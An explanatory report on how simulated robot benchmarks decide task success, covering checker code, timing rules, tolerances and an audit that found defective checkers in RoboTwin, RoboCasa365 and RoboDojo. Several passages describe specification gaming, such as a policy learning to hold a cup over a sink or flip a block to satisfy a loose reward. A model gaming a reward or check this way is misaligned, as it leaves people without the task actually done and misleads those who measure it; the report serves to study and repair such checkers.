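# Success predicates in simulated benchmarks: how they define a task, how they go wrong and how to validate them

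## What is a success predicate, and why does it act as the specification?

A success predicate is a true-or-false condition on the state of a simulated world. Benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, use these conditions to decide whether an agent completed a task. The agent might be a robot arm in a simulated kitchen or a program that operates a simulated web shop. Code looks up a few numbers during or after the attempt and returns success or failure, so nobody has to watch.

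In an invented household task, the *instruction*, which is the task as the agent receives it in words, is "put the cup in the sink". The *simulator* is the program that computes how the arm, the cup and the sink move and collide. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one instant, such as positions, orientations and joint angles. The *policy* is the trained model that chooses the arm's actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and the instruction as input and output robot actions. An *episode* or *rollout* is one attempt, from the initial state to a verdict or a time limit.

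Suppose the benchmark's designer counts an episode as a success when the cup's centre is within 5 cm of the sink's centre, measured horizontally. That condition is the *success predicate*, the 5 cm is its *tolerance*, and the code that evaluates it is the *checker*. "Success detector" is the broader term for anything that judges whether an episode succeeded, including a trained model or a person. If the policy attempts the task from 50 different starting positions and the checker passes 41 of those episodes, the benchmark reports a success rate of 82%.

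*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) expresses the success rate as an expectation, S(m, c) = E[Y | m, c], where m is the model, c is the evaluation conditions, and Y is 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't specify how Y is determined, but in a simulated benchmark the checker determines it.

### The intended set and the accepted set

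Call the whole sequence of states in one episode an execution. Let I, the intended set, contain every execution that fulfils the instruction, and let A, the accepted set, contain every execution that the checker passes. Many benchmarks end an episode at the first state that satisfies the predicate. If g(s) is 1 when state s satisfies it and 0 otherwise, then

A = { (s₀, s₁, …, s_T) : g(s_t) = 1 for some t ≤ T }.

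With a perfect predicate, A and I would be the same set. A *false success* is an execution in A but outside I, meaning the checker passes it although the robot did not do what the instruction asked. A *false rejection* is an execution in I but outside A. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the two names in its title for these errors.

The checker for the cup task can produce both false successes and false failures. It passes an episode in which the gripper holds the cup 30 cm above the drain and never lets go, because the rule doesn't include height. If the robot is carrying the cup across the sink to a dish rack on the far side, the episode ends in success halfway there. The checker also counts it as a success if the arm knocks the cup off a shelf and the cup bounces through the middle of the basin and onto the floor. A false failure can occur when the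 cup stands upright in a corner of the basin, where it is plainly in the sink but its centre may be 19 cm from the middle. And if the sink has two bowls, the centre of the whole unit is on the divider between them, so the checker rejects a cup in the middle of either bowl.

A wider tolerance does not fix this. In a basin 40 cm long and 30 cm wide, the designer needs a tolerance of about 20 cm to accept the cup in the corner. But the long edges are only 15 cm from the middle, so the checker would also pass a cup standing on the counter behind the sink. A rectangular region would fit the basin better, and requiring the gripper to be open would exclude some of the hovering cups. However, each extra condition needs its own threshold and could add a requirement that isn't in the instruction.

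Software engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a predicate that determines whether a program's behaviour under test is acceptable. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In the cup task, the predicate is sound if A lies inside I, and complete if I lies inside A. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both. They define the two properties against a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, and add that it can be known only in trivial cases.

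For robot tasks, the usual stand-in is a person. Song and colleagues define success by whether someone who reads the instruction and looks at the scene would say the robot fulfilled it, based on the state at which the benchmark scored the attempt. The boundary of I is therefore imprecise. Two people might disagree about a cup lying on its side in the basin, or one that the robot swept in with its elbow, but they would be unlikely to disagree about the cup on the floor.

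Some researchers treat the simulator's state as the ground truth. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) defines a false success as an episode that a simple check on the robot's own sensors flagged as successful, while the object's simulated pose relative to its target showed a failure. The check on simulator state is then the standard for judging another detector. But that check is also a success detector as this report uses the term, and it can be wrong about whether the instruction was carried out even when every number in the state is exact.

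### Why the predicate does the work of a specification

A specification states what counts as having done the job. In *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, a goal predicate fills that role, although the instruction is the only statement of the task that the policy receives. *LIBERO* starts from the standard description of a robot learning problem, in which a reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. It replaces that function with a goal predicate g : S → {0, 1}, where S is the set of possible states. A task is then a pair (μ₀, g), where μ₀ is a distribution of initial states. The robot's objective is to maximise the expected sum of g(s_t) over the episode, and the simulation stops once every part of the predicate is true.

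That pair does not include the instruction. Liu and colleagues wrote their predicates to match the instructions, and their policies take the instructions as input. However, the scoring does not use the instructions, so any mismatch between an instruction and its predicate counts against a policy that follows the instruction.

Ide and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch between the instruction and the success predicate. They used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share one scene. In each episode, they gave the model the instruction for a different task from the one the benchmark was scoring, and recorded whether it completed each of the two tasks. Two versions of the SmolVLA model, for example, performed the task they were instructed to do. The benchmark's ordinary scoring gives no credit for this, because the predicate still checks for the original task.

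The same thing has happened by accident. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a task in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, in which the policy receives the prompt "turn on the stove" while the checker requires the stove to be off, because the loading code takes the prompt from an old filename instead of the updated task definition. Their bug fixes raised the baseline policy's success rate on one subset of LIBERO-PRO tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. The policy's weights did not change, so a reader of the original figure would have blamed the policy for a fault in the benchmark.

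A policy can also score well without an instruction if the scene alone shows which predicate applies. *LangForce* (2026) compares a full vision-language-action model with a version that sees only images. On LIBERO-Object, where each scene goes with a single task, the vision-only model succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and the full model in 98.8%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction to tell which predicate applies, the vision-only model fell to 9.8%, about what one would expect from picking one of the ten tasks at random. In a related test, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gave a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, blank instructions and found that its score on the object suite stayed largely unchanged.

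What gives the predicate its authority is that verdicts have consequences, and they have them in three places:

- As a score, the share of episodes that the checker passes is the number by which researchers rank policies.
- As a reward, the verdict tells a learning algorithm which behaviour to reinforce; SimpleVLA-RL, a method for training vision-language-action models, uses the simulator's success check as its only reward.
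- As a filter, it selects training data; MimicGen, a system that turns a few human demonstrations into thousands of simulated trials, keeps only the trials that pass the check.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for verifying robot behaviour, describes all three uses. It points out that a designer writes each predicate once, and the predicate then determines every result the benchmark produces. If the cup rule accepts a cup held in the air, holding the cup there raises a policy's rank and earns reward in training, so a policy may learn to aim for it. The behaviour also enters the next policy's demonstrations as an example of how to put a cup in a sink.

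### What an expert demonstration can establish

To test a checker, designers typically have a person steer the arm through the task, or run a hand-written script that performs it, and confirm that the checker passes the result. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, includes this test in its evaluation. According to Song and colleagues, it keeps a random seed, which fixes the starting scene, only if the scripted expert passes the checker on that seed.

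A pass shows that one member of I lies in A, which rules out a predicate that no correct execution can satisfy. The designer of the two-bowl sink would discover the mistake the first time an expert put the cup in a bowl and got a failure. But a pass does not show whether A contains executions outside I, because the expert finishes the job and so never tests the checker on a half-finished one. It also does not show that the rest of I lies in A, because the expert does the task in one way among many. Running a script from a thousand starting positions adds little, because it mostly repeats the same way of doing the task.

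Two RoboTwin tasks show that a success predicate can be looser or stricter than the task it is meant to check. In "shake bottle", the checker passes the expert, which lifts the bottle and shakes it. Song and colleagues found that it also passes a robot that lifts the bottle 3 cm without shaking it, because the predicate doesn't test for shaking. In "place shoe", the prompt asks only that the shoe end up on the mat, but the scripted expert always leaves the toe pointing left and the checker requires that orientation. Chen and colleagues observed that the checker therefore failed a policy that set the shoe down facing right. The second case is more awkward for validation by demonstration, because the expert and the checker shared an assumption that wasn't in the instruction, so their agreement could not expose it.

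In the cup task, the predicate becomes true as soon as the expert brings the cup within 5 cm of the middle of the sink, even though the gripper still holds it. The benchmark then logs a success and stops. A designer who looks only at the log cannot tell that this happened before the expert finished.

### The predicate as a measuring instrument

A success predicate can also be seen as a measuring instrument. Every instrument has an error rate, and a small error may not matter for the purpose at hand. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) partly supports this view, although it is about the harm that loopholes do. It describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Flipping the block did satisfy the objective, so the article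 considers the loophole unimportant if the aim is to find out whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given objective, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the blocks stacked.

A checker with small error rates still ranks two policies correctly if those rates are the same for both. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of true successes and wrongly accepts 5% of true failures. A policy that truly succeeds in 60% of episodes then scores 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59%, and one that succeeds in 50% scores 50%, so the gap shrinks only from ten points to nine. But suppose the weaker policy often stops with the cup held over the basin, and the checker therefore accepts 30% of its failures. The weaker policy then scores 0.95 × 50 + 0.30 × 50 = 62.5% and ranks above the better one.

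When Song and colleagues re-scored released policies with repaired checkers, the verdict changed on up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks they studied. The 9.1% came from tasks in which they had already found defects, so it probably overstates the effect on that benchmark as a whole. Chen and colleagues, however, found individual tasks on which a repair reversed the ranking of two methods.

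The best evidence that training can tolerate errors in a success predicate comes from language models that write code. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted every test result for randomly chosen groups of attempts at a problem. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the trained model's average score stayed within about one percentage point of the score from training on clean results, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They caution that the overall error rate alone does not describe the feedback a model learns from. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 58 studies of language-model training. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false successes that the policy can learn to trigger may stall it or make it collapse. Counting a cup held over the basin as a success is an error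 of the second kind, because a robot can learn to hold it there.

Whether a predicate is good enough is therefore an empirical question. It depends on how often A and I disagree on the executions that real policies produce, whether those disagreements favour some policies over others, and whether training can steer a policy towards them. Measuring the error rate requires comparing the predicate's verdicts with the instructions and counting the disagreements. Wan and colleagues observe that benchmarks report the error rate of their checks far less often than the success rates those checks produce.

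## How do robot simulators decide that a task is done?

A checker for a robot task works in three steps. It first looks up an object's position, a joint's angle or whether two bodies touch. It then tests conditions on those measurements, usually by comparing each with a tolerance and requiring all the comparisons to hold. Finally, because the test can run at every timestep of an episode, a timing rule decides which result counts. Chen and colleagues compared seven manipulation suites and found rules of this kind in all of them, though the conditions and thresholds vary by task.

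### What the main suites measure and test

LIBERO states its goals as logical predicates over named objects. For "put the bowl on the plate", the goal is roughly On(bowl, plate). RoboVerse, a project that runs many robot benchmarks through one interface, rewrote LIBERO's checker and documented each predicate. "On" is true when the first object is above the second, touches it and lines up with it horizontally. "In" is true when the object is inside an invisible box that belongs to the container. The code lowers the floor of that box by 1 cm, presumably so that an object resting on the bottom does not count as outside. Drawers and knobs have separate ranges for open and closed with a gap between them, so a half-open drawer can be neither. When RoboVerse replayed recorded demonstrations of all 130 tasks, its checker's results always matched those of LIBERO's checker.

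Nothing in this definition of "On" refers to the gripper. The goal can therefore become true while the robot is still holding the bowl.

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities, has a much larger vocabulary. Its goal language, BDDL, joins statements about objects with "and", "or" and "not", and has quantifiers, so a goal can require every plate to be in some cabinet. LIBERO uses a version of the same language for its goals. The first version of BEHAVIOR, from 2021, ran on the simulator iGibson 2.0, and iGibson's *Extended States and Logic States* lists temperature, wetness and dustiness among the properties the simulator tracked. The current version runs on OmniGibson, whose *Object States* covers 34 kinds of state, including "on top" (the object must touch the other object, which must be directly below it), "draped" and "saturated".

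Everyday words like "open" and "inside" have narrow meanings in the code. An object with several doors is open if at least one joint has passed its threshold. OmniGibson's *open_state* treats anything that is not open as closed, without the gap that LIBERO leaves between the two, so a tiny movement at the threshold changes the result. For "inside", the documentation describes a test that shoots rays from the object along three axes and checks that they hit the container along at least two. But the code in OmniGibson's *inside* checks only whether the centre of the object's bounding box is in a volume marked on the container. A long spoon standing in a short mug may fail this test because its centre is above the rim. A comment in the code suggests using points on the object's boundary instead.

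The same file contains a function that places an object inside a container during scene setup, and its checks are far stricter. The object must not overlap anything when it appears, it must touch something within half a second of simulated time, and the container must not shift. The function then lets the object settle and confirms that it is still inside. The success check has none of these requirements, so it counts a ball as inside a box even while the gripper is dangling it there.

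Meta-World, a 2019 suite of 50 single-arm tasks, mostly defines success by distance instead of using a logical vocabulary. In its current version, the third, the reaching task requires the gripper to be within 5 cm of a target, and the pick-and-place task requires the object to be within 7 cm of its goal. Neither test depends on the robot's speed or grip.

ManiSkill has a similar pick-and-place task, PickCube, with a tolerance of 2.5 cm. The region in which it accepts the object's centre is about 22 times smaller than Meta-World's, since volume grows with the cube of the radius. PickCube also requires the robot to be still. Gu, Chen and colleagues explain in *An Open-source Recipe for Building Simulated Robot Manipulation Benchmarks* that they added this condition on purpose when they built ManiSkill2, the suite's 2023 version. They call the distance threshold a hyperparameter of the success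 metric, meaning a number the designer chooses, and note that the metric helps set a task's difficulty. Hao Su Lab's *Environments*, the documentation for ManiSkill2, gives PickCube the same tolerance and stillness condition, so the current version has kept the rule.

The task determines what must be still. For stacking one cube on another, ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* requires the red cube to be on the green one to within half a cube's size, static, and out of the robot's grasp. RoboEval's *Manipulation Tasks* defines a nearly identical task through contacts alone. The bottom block must touch the table, the top block must touch the bottom block but not the table, and neither gripper may hold a block. This avoids choosing a distance, but all four conditions are also briefly true while a badly placed block is tipping off. ManiSkill's stillness condition is meant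 to exclude that case.

Simulators also set tolerances on angle and overlap. In ManiSkill's task of standing a peg upright, the peg's angle must be within 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees) of vertical, and its height within 5 mm of the correct value. In ManiSkill's task of sliding a T-shaped block onto a matching outline, the overlap threshold is 0.90 (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_t*). ManiSkill2's kit-assembly task combined limits on position (2 cm), rotation (4 degrees) and height (3 mm).

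Some instructions, such as "Rotate the red block to the right", describe a change rather than a target state, so a single snapshot can't show whether the task is done. CALVIN, a 2021 benchmark set at a simulated desk, saves the state when a subtask begins and compares later states with it. The rotation counts if the block has turned more than 60 degrees since then. RoboVerse includes a similar checker, which stores an object's position at reset and measures how far it has moved along one axis. If any coordinate is not a number, as can happen when the physics computation breaks down, this checker returns success for every episode running in that batch.

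RLBench, a suite of 100 tasks from 2019, lets designers define success by combining ready-made conditions. One condition requires an invisible proximity sensor, such as a box-shaped region inside a bin, to detect the object. The sensor's size and position partly determine how precisely the object must be placed. Other conditions test how far a joint has moved or whether the gripper is empty.

In object-goal navigation, a robot searches a building for a type of object, such as a chair. The usual rule, which dates from 2020, requires the robot to issue a stop command within 1 m of any chair, at a spot from which it could see the chair by turning its camera. Because the stop command is part of the predicate, a robot that reaches a chair but never issues the command fails.

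| Suite and task | Quantity read | Condition | Tolerance | Moment of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, "On" | Positions and contact of two objects | Above, touching and aligned | Limit on horizontal offset | First step at which the whole goal is true |
| LIBERO, "In" | Object position, container's box | Inside the box | Floor lowered by 1 cm | Same |
| Meta-World, pick and place | Object and goal positions | Close enough | 7 cm | Any step |
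| ManiSkill, PickCube | Cube and goal positions, joint velocities | Close enough and robot still | 2.5 cm; velocity 0.2 | Recorded at every step |
| CALVIN, rotate block | Orientation at the subtask's start and now | Turned far enough | 60 degrees | First step at which the change is large enough |
| RLBench, object in bin | Proximity sensor, gripper contents | Object detected, gripper empty where required | Size of the sensor | First step at which all conditions are met |
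| BEHAVIOR, "Inside" | Centre of the object's bounding box | Point lies in a marked volume | Shape of the volume | First step at which the whole goal is true |
| Object-goal navigation | Robot and object positions, stop command | Close enough, with the object viewable | 1 m | When the robot stops |

### One checker, line by line

PickCube is short enough to follow in full. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the objective is to grasp a red cube and move it to a goal position. Simplified, the checker is:

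```
1  d       = distance(cube.centre, goal)
2  placed  = (d <= 0.025)              # metres
3  grasped = robot.is_grasping(cube)
4  still   = robot.is_static(0.2)      # limit on joint velocity
5  success = placed AND still
```

Lines 1, 3 and 4 take measurements, and line 4 also applies a threshold. Lines 2 and 5 run tests. Line 3 computes whether the robot is holding the cube, but line 5 does not use the result.

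Suppose the goal is at (0.050, 0.030, 0.030), in metres, with the last number giving the height above the table. The default cube is 4 cm wide, according to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube_cfgs*, so its centre is at a height of 0.020 when it rests on the table. Three invented final states give these results:

| | Held at the goal | Held at the edge | Pushed along the table |
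|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's centre | (0.052, 0.031, 0.034) | (0.050, 0.055, 0.030) | (0.062, 0.039, 0.020) |
| Line 1: d | 0.0046 | 0.0250 | 0.0180 |
| Line 2: placed | true | true | true |
| Line 3: grasped | true | true | false |
| Line 4: still | true | true | true |
| Line 5: success | true | true | true |

The first state is plainly right. In the second, the cube's centre is exactly 2.5 cm from the goal, and the cube passes because line 2 uses "less than or equal to". It would fail a millimetre further out. At 2.5 cm, the goal point is 5 mm outside the cube's nearest face, and people might well disagree about whether the cube has arrived.

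In the third state, the robot pushed the cube across the table with closed fingers and stopped, without ever picking it up. This is a false success because the task description calls for a grasp, but it can happen only when the goal is low. The simulator draws the goal's height at random from a 30 cm range that starts at the height of the resting cube. A cube on the table can satisfy line 2 if the goal falls in the lowest 2.5 cm, which happens in about one episode in twelve. The cube and the goal are both placed at random in the same 20 cm square, so in roughly one episode in 400 the cube starts at the goal and a robot that did nothing would pass.

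The training reward, computed in the same file, does take account of the grasp. The robot earns a point for holding the cube, and more for bringing a held cube closer to the goal. Unsuccessful states earn at most 4, but whenever the condition on line 5 is true, the code replaces the total with 5, so the robot gets the full 5 for the pushed cube too.

Line 4 allows more movement than the word "static" suggests. For a rotating joint, a limit of 0.2 means 0.2 radians per second. The robot's base is about 60 cm from the middle of the work area, so turning only the base joint, just under the limit, moves the gripper at about 12 cm per second. At that speed, the cube takes about 0.4 seconds to cross the accepted region through its centre. At 20 control steps per second, the original ManiSkill2 rate that Gu and colleagues give, the checker would record success about eight times as the cube passed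 through.

### When the verdict becomes final

Whether those eight steps count as a success depends on the timing rule. With g_t short for g(s_t), the predicate's value at step t, and T the last step the episode could reach, there are three common-sense ways to turn the string of ones and zeros into a verdict:

- *Any step*: success if g_t = 1 at least once.
- *Last step*: success if g_T = 1.
- *Held*: success if g_t = 1 for k steps in a row.

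Meta-World's *Evaluation* counts an episode as a success if the success flag is 1 "at any point during the episode, not just ...", and its sample code moves on to the next episode as soon as that happens or after 500 steps. According to OmniGibson's *predicate_goal*, a BEHAVIOR episode ends as soon as all the goal's predicates are satisfied, as in LIBERO. Wan and colleagues classify goal predicates as tests of the final state, which is accurate for these suites only in the sense that the episode ends at the first state that passes the test.

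ManiSkill's evaluation instructions instead turn off stopping at success, let every episode run its full length and record several success and failure measures. These show whether the robot ever succeeded and whether it was still succeeding at the end. Readers therefore need to know which success measure a paper reports. RLinf's *Logs and Results*, for example, describes a training toolkit whose evaluation log reports "success_once", which requires the robot to succeed at only one point in an episode.

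Three invented PickCube episodes, each 50 steps long, show how much the rules can differ. In this example, the held rule requires success for 10 steps in a row.

| What happens | Steps at which the conditions are true | Any step | Last step | Held for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube reaches the goal, then slips and falls | 30–36 | success | failure | failure |
| The cube arrives late and stays | 45–50 | success | success | failure |
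| The cube stays for a while, then the arm knocks it away | 20–34 | success | failure | success |

The success rate is 100% under the any-step rule. It is 33% under each of the other two, but they count different episodes as successes, so equal scores can mean different things. Any episode that passes either of the other rules also passes the any-step rule. Because the any-step rule checks for success at every step and needs only one, a longer time limit can raise a policy's score but never lower it. Under the last-step rule, a longer limit can also lower the score, because the robot has more time to undo a finished task. A flaw of the held rule is that the second episode fails because time ran out, although nothing went wrong with the cube.

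Requiring stillness is a simple substitute for requiring the success condition to last several steps. An object at rest and out of the gripper will probably still be there a second later, so testing for both at one instant gives much of the benefit without counting steps. PickCube's version is weaker because it tests the robot's motion, not the cube's, and doesn't require release. That is reasonable for a goal that may be 30 cm in the air, where letting go would undo the task.

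A checker can also account for the past by reading a quantity that records it. In OmniGibson, an object is "frozen" if its current temperature is below a threshold, but "burnt" if its temperature has ever exceeded one, because the simulator keeps a running maximum. Burnt toast therefore still counts as burnt after it cools, whichever timing rule applies.

In CALVIN, the timing of a verdict also affects what the robot does next. Wan and colleagues describe CALVIN's main test as a chain of five subtasks, scored by how many the robot completes in order. The robot receives the next instruction when the current subtask passes, so a premature verdict interrupts its motion, and it starts the next subtask from wherever its arm is at that moment.

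### Why designers choose rules like these

The main advantage of checking success in a simulator is that it must already compute the cube's position to move the cube, so reading that position takes almost no extra computation and involves no measurement error. On a real robot, the position has to be estimated. When Gu and colleagues ran PickCube on a physical arm, they estimated the cube's pose from camera images only at the start and at the moment of grasping. After that, they inferred it from the gripper's movement, assuming the cube stayed fixed in the fingers. This worked well enough for its purpose, which was to supply the policy with input, but a success check based on the same estimate could not detect a dropped cube, because the estimate would follow the empty gripper to the goal.

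People could watch the simulated episodes instead, but even recording the videos is slow. On the RoboTwin benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured 86.4 seconds per episode without recording and 160.4 seconds with it. A coded check adds a few comparisons per step and can run in many simulations at once. It also gives the same verdict for the same recorded quantities in any laboratory that runs the same code, which human judges cannot guarantee. However, it repeats its mistakes as well, so line 5 will pass an episode in which the robot pushed the cube every time, while a person might notice the push on a second viewing.

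Predicates can also be reused. Once somebody has written "inside", it can be used for apples in bowls and books in boxes, so a new task needs little more than a scene, an instruction and a goal. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a library of predicates and a list of the objects in a scene, and the model writes the code for new tasks. Automatic checks then confirm that the code is valid, that the objects it names are available, and that anything meant to go inside a container will fit. These checks would not catch a valid predicate that tests for something other than what the instruction describes.

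## How often do checkers disagree with the instruction?

Expert demonstrations rarely reach the states in which a checker and its instruction disagree, so finding those states requires a deliberate search. In November 2026, Song and colleagues presented SimAudit, a pipeline that uses a language model to find them. They ran it on 142 tasks from three simulated manipulation benchmarks and confirmed 61 defects in 49 of the tasks. Forty of the defects are false successes and 21 are false rejections.

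To measure how often checker defects cause wrong verdicts, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored trained policies with both the old and new versions. On RoboTwin 2.0, the only benchmark they re-scored in full, the two versions disagreed on 3.1% to 5.6% of episodes, depending on the policy.

### How SimAudit finds a defect

In RoboTwin's "place object stand" task, the robot has to put an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand. SimAudit works through each task in four stages called read, guess, stage and review.

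In the *read* stage, a language-model agent receives the instruction templates, the checker and every function it calls, the evaluation loop, and the scripted expert if there is one. The agent first writes down what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, so that the checker's conditions don't influence how it reads the task. It then writes down what the checker accepts, using only the code. In the stand example, the instruction requires the object to be on the stand. The checker requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the commands to both grippers to be "open". It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

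In the *guess* stage, the agent proposes up to four states that the checker might misjudge. For each one it predicts the checker's verdict and the opposite verdict from a person, and names the line of code responsible. It also says how to build the state and what measurement would confirm the guess. Its four ideas for the stand were:

- the robot holds the object above the stand and never sets it down;
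- the open command goes out while the fingers are still closed;
- the object lands off-centre but within the tolerance;
- the robot pushes the stand along with the object.

To *stage* a guess, the agent writes a short program, or probe, that builds the state in the unmodified simulator. The probe can run the scripted expert or single robot motions, set a gripper command, or move an object and let it settle. For the first guess, the probe grasped the mouse with the benchmark's own motions, carried it over the stand, lifted it and commanded the gripper to open. The checker returned failure before the command and success on the next physics step, which ended the episode with the mouse still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand.

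The *review* stage is needed because the agent that made the guess also wrote the probe that tested it. The probe might put an object below the tabletop, or describe a standing bottle as lying down. SimAudit runs the probe again with cameras pointed at the objects. A separate vision-language model is then given the instruction, the frames and the checker's value at each frame, but not the code. In this case, the frames showed a mouse in mid-air while the checker returned success, and the model confirmed the defect.

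A defect counts only if a robot could reach the state that exposes it. The robot's own motions must produce that state under simulated physics, or the state must be a pose in which a released object comes to rest. Song and colleagues excluded states that exist only because the probe teleported something, such as an object floating in midair. States that expose the same flaw in the same task count as one defect.

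### From 568 guesses to 61 defects

The agent proposed the maximum of four states for each of the 142 tasks, 568 in total, so a higher limit might have revealed more defects. The checker returned the predicted verdict for 183 states. For the other 385, the agent had presumably misread the code or failed to build the intended state.

Review then removed about two thirds of the 183 guesses that SimAudit would otherwise have reported as defects. Of the 91 guesses reviewed on RoboTwin, 31 were distinct defects and one was a repeat. Another 37 relied on teleportation, and in 19 the pictures contradicted the claim or showed what a person could reasonably call a success. In the last three, the pictures didn't show the claimed state.

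Two annotators independently examined the pictures for the remaining 61 cases and agreed that the checker was wrong in every one. They also examined 50 randomly chosen candidates that the review had rejected and found no real defects. That result is still statistically compatible with around five mistaken rejections among the roughly 120 rejected candidates.

The figure of 61 is best read as a minimum, because nobody knows how many defects the agent missed. There is a hint of this in the "adjust bottle" task. Song and colleagues report that the checker never tests the bottle's orientation. Chen and colleagues, who audited seven benchmarks by hand, report instead that the checker restricts the bottle's sideways position, which the prompt doesn't mention.

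The search cost an average of $0.78 in model calls and took 18 minutes per task, or about $111 and 43 hours for all 142 tasks if run one after another.

### Why the three benchmarks err in different directions

RoboTwin 2.0, the benchmark for two-armed robots, supplied 50 of the tasks, and RoboCasa365, a suite of kitchen tasks, supplied another 50. The other 42 were the simulated tasks in RoboDojo, which pairs them with tests on real robots (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). SimAudit found at least one defect in half of the RoboTwin tasks and in about a quarter of the tasks from each of the other two benchmarks.

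Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

| Cause | Wrong verdict it produces | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | False success | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | False rejection | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Proxy signal | Either | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose geometry | False success | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Transient success | False success | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All defects | | 31 | 18 | 12 |

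A missing condition is something the instruction asks for but the checker doesn't test, such as the shaking in "shake bottle". An unstated requirement is a condition that appears only in the checker. In "pick dual bottles", the instruction is to pick up one bottle with each arm, but the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table. A proxy signal is a quantity the checker reads instead of the physical fact that matters, usually the command sent to the gripper. Loose geometry means the accepted region is too large, so a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as being inside it. A transient success is a condition that holds only for a moment, for example while a stack is falling over.

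Four of the five causes can produce errors in only one direction because of how checkers work. Most checkers join their conditions with "and", so leaving out a condition, widening a region or accepting a momentary state enlarges the set of executions they accept, and adding a condition shrinks it. The audit also found that the causes differ between benchmarks.

In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are false successes. Many of its checkers share helper functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, and every task that calls a helper inherits its tolerance. As a result, fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and a mug upside down under the spout counts as ready for coffee.

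In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 defects are false rejections, all caused by unstated requirements. The most common is a specific orientation for objects that look the same after half a turn. For example, the checker records a failure if the robot places a digit 8 upside down. The same problem affects a tape measure and a tile with an arithmetic operator on it. So at least on the tasks with known defects, RoboDojo's simulated success rates tend to be too low, rather than too high as people usually worry.

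An unstated requirement could be seen as a fault in either the checker or the instruction. Song and colleagues treat the instruction as correct and delete any condition it doesn't mention. A designer could reply that the bottles were always supposed to go to the centre and that the instruction should say so. Chen and colleagues repaired the instruction for one RoboTwin task, "blocks ranking size". Either change would make the checker and the instruction agree, but deleting the condition makes the task easier, while adding it to the instruction keeps the task as hard and makes the requirement clear to the policy. In both cases, the original score was unfair to a policy that followed the instruction.

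### The gripper command is not the gripper

RoboTwin's largest group of defects arises because its checker uses the last opening the policy commanded, not the actual position of the fingers, to decide whether a gripper is open. High values mean open. A release requires a command above 0.8, and a grasp requires one below 0.2.

This produces false successes because the command changes before the fingers move. RoboTwin's physics advances in 4-millisecond steps, and the checker can return success on the first step after an open command, when the fingers have barely moved. In "place mouse pad", the benchmark records the mouse as placed while the robot is holding it above the mat. In "stamp seal", the episode ends before the seal touches anything.

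It also produces false rejections, because the thresholds leave a wide band in the middle. In "place empty cup", the cup can be standing on its coaster with the arm well out of the way, yet the checker returns failure while the command is 0.7. Some policies output continuous gripper values that don't reach the extremes, so they can finish the task and still score zero. Altogether, the gripper command accounts for nine false successes and six false rejections in RoboTwin.

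Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that the verdict depends on the commanded gripper opening. Their study, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, is mainly about contact errors in the physics engine. They built a tool that replays a recorded episode with every position exactly matching the original, and used it on 12 failed episodes of a bowl-stacking task. Unless the tool also restored the commanded gripper opening at each step, only 7 of the 12 verdicts came out the same. The bowls and the robot had moved in exactly the same way, so the other five verdicts must have changed from failure to success because of the commanded opening, which isn't part of the physical scene.

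The scripted expert can hide problems like these because designers write it alongside the checker. RoboTwin's "open laptop" task is an extreme case. Its checker looks up which arm the robot is using, a value that only the expert's script sets, so the check works in demonstrations but breaks in a normal evaluation of a policy. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* advises users to avoid the task for this reason.

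### When the episode ends too soon

All three benchmarks end an episode at the first state the checker accepts, so a momentary reading decides the result. Relying on the gripper command would cause fewer errors if the benchmarks waited a fraction of a second, by which time the fingers would have opened and the object would have landed or not.

"Stack blocks three" shows the same problem without any proxy. The checker compares neighbouring blocks and allows each to overhang the one below by a certain amount. Suppose three equal cubes of width *w* are stacked with each upper cube shifted a distance *d* from the one below, in the same direction. A single cube stays on the one below if *d* is less than *w*/2. But the top two cubes together have their centre of mass 1.5*d* from the middle of the bottom cube, so they topple once *d* exceeds *w*/3. If the shift is between *w*/3 and *w*/2, each pair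 is therefore stable on its own, but the stack falls. In the case SimAudit built, the blocks passed at the first step and were falling within 60 milliseconds. The checker's value had returned to false by then, but the episode had already ended.

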